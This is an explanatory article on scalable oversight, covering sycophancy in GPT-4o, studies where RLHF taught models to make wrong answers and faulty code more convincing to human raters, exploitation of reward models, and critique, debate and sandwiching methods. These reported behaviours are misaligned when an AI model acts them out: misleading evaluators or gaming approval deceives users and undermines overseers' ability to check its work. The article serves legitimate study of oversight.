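The user trial failed as a check on the reward because, like the thumbs signal used in training, it measured whether users liked the answers. Both could show good results while the model gave worse advice. The testers were judging the model against a description of how it should behave.

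OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases for these problems based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated tests and user trials, and let volunteers try some models before release.

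## Training on work that people cannot judge unaided

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o, because people can usually recognise heavy flattery. But people are much less likely to notice a subtle mistake in a long proof, a large program or a legal opinion. Researchers call the problem of supervising models on such work "scalable oversight".

As the chest pain example showed, an evaluator that matches unreliable raters more closely also copies their mistakes more closely. Suppose a share c of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve a share a of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

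approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

If half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, overall approval is 60%. Raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 60% would raise approval to 64%. Instead making the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, would raise approval to 70%. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would give the policy more reward for the second change.

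Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early example from a simulation, in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. Lang and Forré suggest crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. In their model, an evaluator scores a clip by adding up its features:

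score = sum of (how strongly the evaluator believes a feature is present × how much they value it)

If the developer knows that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, a high score is evidence that grasping is valuable, but not that hovering is. This works only if beliefs vary enough. If evaluators believe that the hand is touching the ball exactly when they believe it is grasping it, their scores can't show which of the two they value. The proposal is purely theoretical, and its hardest requirement is knowing what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large model might stand in for people's concepts.

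### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a policy to mislead people. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the second task, the policy wrote a program. Computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could write tests and run the code.

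The team trained the first policy against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. Rewards are usually judged by how well they agree with people, and this one's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, only slightly below the evaluators' correlation of 0.63 with one another.

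| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training (%) | Wrong answers approved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on both versions of the question-answering policy and spent slightly longer on code from the programming policy after it was trained. When the team trained policies on true correctness instead, the policies improved and misled people far less often.

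The original question-answering policy often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, it invented statistics that were more plausible and made consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

### A replication that disputes the training setup

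In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results. They found that the training process cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The policy could gain reward mainly by sounding right. In the replication, it learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

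Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer base model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the other changes, the policy learned little, yet accuracy did not fall as reward rose. The older model or the lack of reasoning must therefore have contributed too. The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming setting, training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs,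 which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that policy.

In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved more wrong answers, so a policy can become more misleading without anyone intending it. It is still uncertain how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models.

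### Giving raters a critique

One response is to have a model point out possible faults before a person judges the work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a reviewer would. The team then trained the critic with RLHF on people's comparisons of critiques.

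CriticGPT found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone. A critique helps because a person can test a specific claim, such as that a function fails on an empty list, in a moment, while finding the same fault unaided might take an hour.

This help depends on the critic noticing the fault. Wen and colleagues complained that most studies had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. In a later study, from 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that language models often could not show why a subtly wrong program fails, even when they could write a correct one. If the critic misses a fault, the rater may also feel reassured and stop looking.

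### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't judge a whole report may be able to judge its individual claims. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers first train models on tasks that people can evaluate. These models then help people evaluate harder tasks, and developers use the resulting judgements to train the next models. People still make the final judgement at each stage, but with more and more help.

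Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used difficult questions with two possible answers to test a simple automated form of splitting. A language model broke each proposed answer into factual claims, a second step checked the claims by searching the web, and the model combined the results into a verdict. The verdicts were no more accurate than the answers a model gave when asked the questions directly.

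Splitting a problem into parts can fail because every part can be right while the conclusion is wrong. A treatment plan might name two drugs that are each at a safe dose but dangerous together. Someone still has to work out how the parts interact, which can be as hard as the original problem.

### Debate between models

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Developers can use the verdicts as rewards. The method relies on true arguments having an advantage, for instance because an opponent can point to the weakest step in a false argument, so that the judge has to assess only that step.

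Human judges in studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) did better with debates than with a single model adviser. But the adviser in these studies had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant usually gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct, so agreeing with it is a much better strategy than it was in those experiments.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the adviser choose which answer to argue for and used weaker language models as judges. In this setup, debate had no consistent advantage overall. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model chose the wrong answer, but worse when it chose the right one. Whether debate is worth using therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious those errors are.

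### Training on easier tasks

Developers can also collect human judgements only on tasks that people judge well and hope that the policy behaves the same way on harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tested this with competition mathematics by training reward models on easier problems and using them to score solutions to harder ones, which improved results on the harder problems. The researchers could measure the improvement because the hard problems had known answers.

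Without known answers, a developer has to predict whether good behaviour will carry over to work that people cannot check. A policy that gives honest summaries of short articles may have learned to be honest, or only to avoid errors that a reader would catch. It would behave the same way on short articles in either case, but differently on a 500-page archive.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can test these methods now by choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The non-experts supervise the model with the method's help, and the experts check the result. Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the two groups'. The non-experts stand in for people supervising a future model that no expert can check.

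In an early test, published in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model alone. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, the set of long passages that Wen and colleagues also used. The result seemed encouraging because the people had no tools beyond the conversation.

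Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model, both in the original data and in a repeat of the experiment. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. The model scores 70%, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, the pair scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5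 points. If the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. This explanation does not cover QuALITY, where people may have contributed reading skills instead of facts.

### Two experiments with non-experts

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects they were unlikely to know. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered four two-choice questions each. They recorded a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and the instructions said it was right most of the time but not always. Before the conversation, half the participants also read the model's best argument for each answer, a setup similar to a one-round debate.

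| First experiment | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55 |
| People afterwards, without both arguments | 69 |
| People afterwards, with both arguments | 73 |
| Model alone | 75 |

The four-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Across both groups, participants scored 71% afterwards, significantly worse than the model alone. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but by implication they rejected its correct answer about 100 times. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants had noticed the model contradicting itself, put together the right answer from several questions, or both. A more capable model may contradict itself less often.

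Participants who read both arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each for at least $840. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

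The lists did not help. People with them answered correctly 73% of the time and people without them 74%, about the same as the model. In the first wave of participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave, which had clearer instructions and a bonus of $15 for most correct answers. Experts had judged only about 40% of the listed questions likely to guide a non-expert well, so better lists might have helped.

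Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored close to chance. The group was small, so these results suggest only that some people are far better at this work than others.

### More confident in wrong answers

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research provided some information. But someone who is more confident in a wrong answer after 20 minutes of checking gives a developer a worse label than someone who admits to guessing.

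Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. If a model attributes a patient's chest pain to a pulled muscle, a reader can confirm that pulled muscles cause chest pain and that rest helps them heal. Neither fact rules out a heart problem, but each may make the diagnosis seem more reliable.

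The same bias could affect people who never see the model's answer, because a rater who knows that the model is usually right may guess what it would say and favour that answer from the start. Recchia and colleagues therefore want any method of assistance to beat a simple baseline, in which people see the model's preferred answer and can accept it. In 2025 they knew of no published method that had done so with human judges and a leading model.

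In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, they caution that their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested and are little evidence of how promising scalable oversight is in general. The experiments used two-choice questions and people whose motivation varied, and did not train a policy on the judgements. The experiments do show that giving people more information about an answer can leave their accuracy unchanged.

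### Updating a reward model with written feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies an easier case, in which experts can judge the work but have time for only a small part of it. An expert writes reviews of some outputs, and a weaker reward model learns from the reviews and supplies the rewards. After further training, the expert reviews new outputs, and the reward model learns from those reviews too. In some versions, the team updates the reward model as soon as the expert's scores begin to fall.

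The expert in these experiments was itself a language model, from Anthropic's Claude Opus series. It reviewed short stories by the small open model Qwen3-8B, and plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. The weaker reward model started out as a copy of the policy. Ye and Benton measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (score after training directly on the expert − starting score)

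The expert gives all three scores. The table also shows how many times fewer expert reviews each method needed than direct training did.

| Source of the reward | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model with rubrics based on reviews | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, 30 times fewer reviews |
| Weaker model fine-tuned on reviews | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer reviews | 100%, 10 times fewer reviews |

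With more reviews, fine-tuning also recovered the whole gap for stories, but the saving was then only a factor of three. When the reward model learned only to predict the expert's scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A reward model trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores, so a human expert might not need to give scores.

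The saving is large, but expert reviews would still be expensive. The lighter run with research plans began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. If each review took a person half an hour, the first 3,000 would cost about $166,500 at Mercor's average rate. The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs per method. It also treats the expert's score as correct, so recovering the whole gap means that the model's work scores as high with the expert as it would after direct training.

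### Whether assisted judgement can keep up

Optimism about assisted judgement rests mainly on the idea that checking work is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed this in their 2018 proposal. A person who could never find a proof may be able to follow one, and a reader can confirm a quotation in seconds given the page number. As the models being trained improve, the models that help people check the work improve too, so checking need not become harder at the same rate.

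Judging work is most clearly easier than producing it when a single fault is enough to reject it. A rater can reject a program after finding one input on which it fails, but to approve it the rater needs reason to believe that no such input exists, which can take longer than writing the program did. Training relies on both approvals and rejections, and a policy learns to exploit the wrongful approvals.

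Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the idea fails for an important kind of research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable model is safe, and they assume that these agents are not trying to sabotage the research. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own.

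They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Deciding what safety tests imply about a model's behaviour in the world may be one of them, because nobody can safely check the answer by giving a dangerous model the chance to do harm.

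The argument is that training on approval for such tasks removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Models may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make and that reviewers do not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Human research contains errors too, but people have not been trained as intensely to win approval.

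Checking each study separately would not be enough either, because the studies may share a source of error. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues say that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way of dealing with such shared errors.

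In many sciences, later experiments expose mistaken judgements. Physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether until evidence and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their paper presents no experiments, and they acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch.

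Both sides could be right about different tasks. Supporters of assisted judgement would need to show that it beats accepting the model's answer, especially on questions the model gets wrong. That advantage would have to last as models improve and questions get harder, and after developers train a policy to win the assisted raters' approval. None of the experiments with human judges described here tested whether it lasts after such training.

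Bowkis and colleagues' claim could be tested by comparing research by models with research by people. Reviewers would assess both with the same help and time, without knowing which was which, and researchers would then count the errors in the work the reviewers approved. The claim would be supported if the models' approved work contained more errors and further training on approval widened the difference. The test would need questions whose answers someone other than the reviewers knows, such as findings that laboratories have confirmed but not yet published. It would not show how far the result applies to questions that nobody can check.
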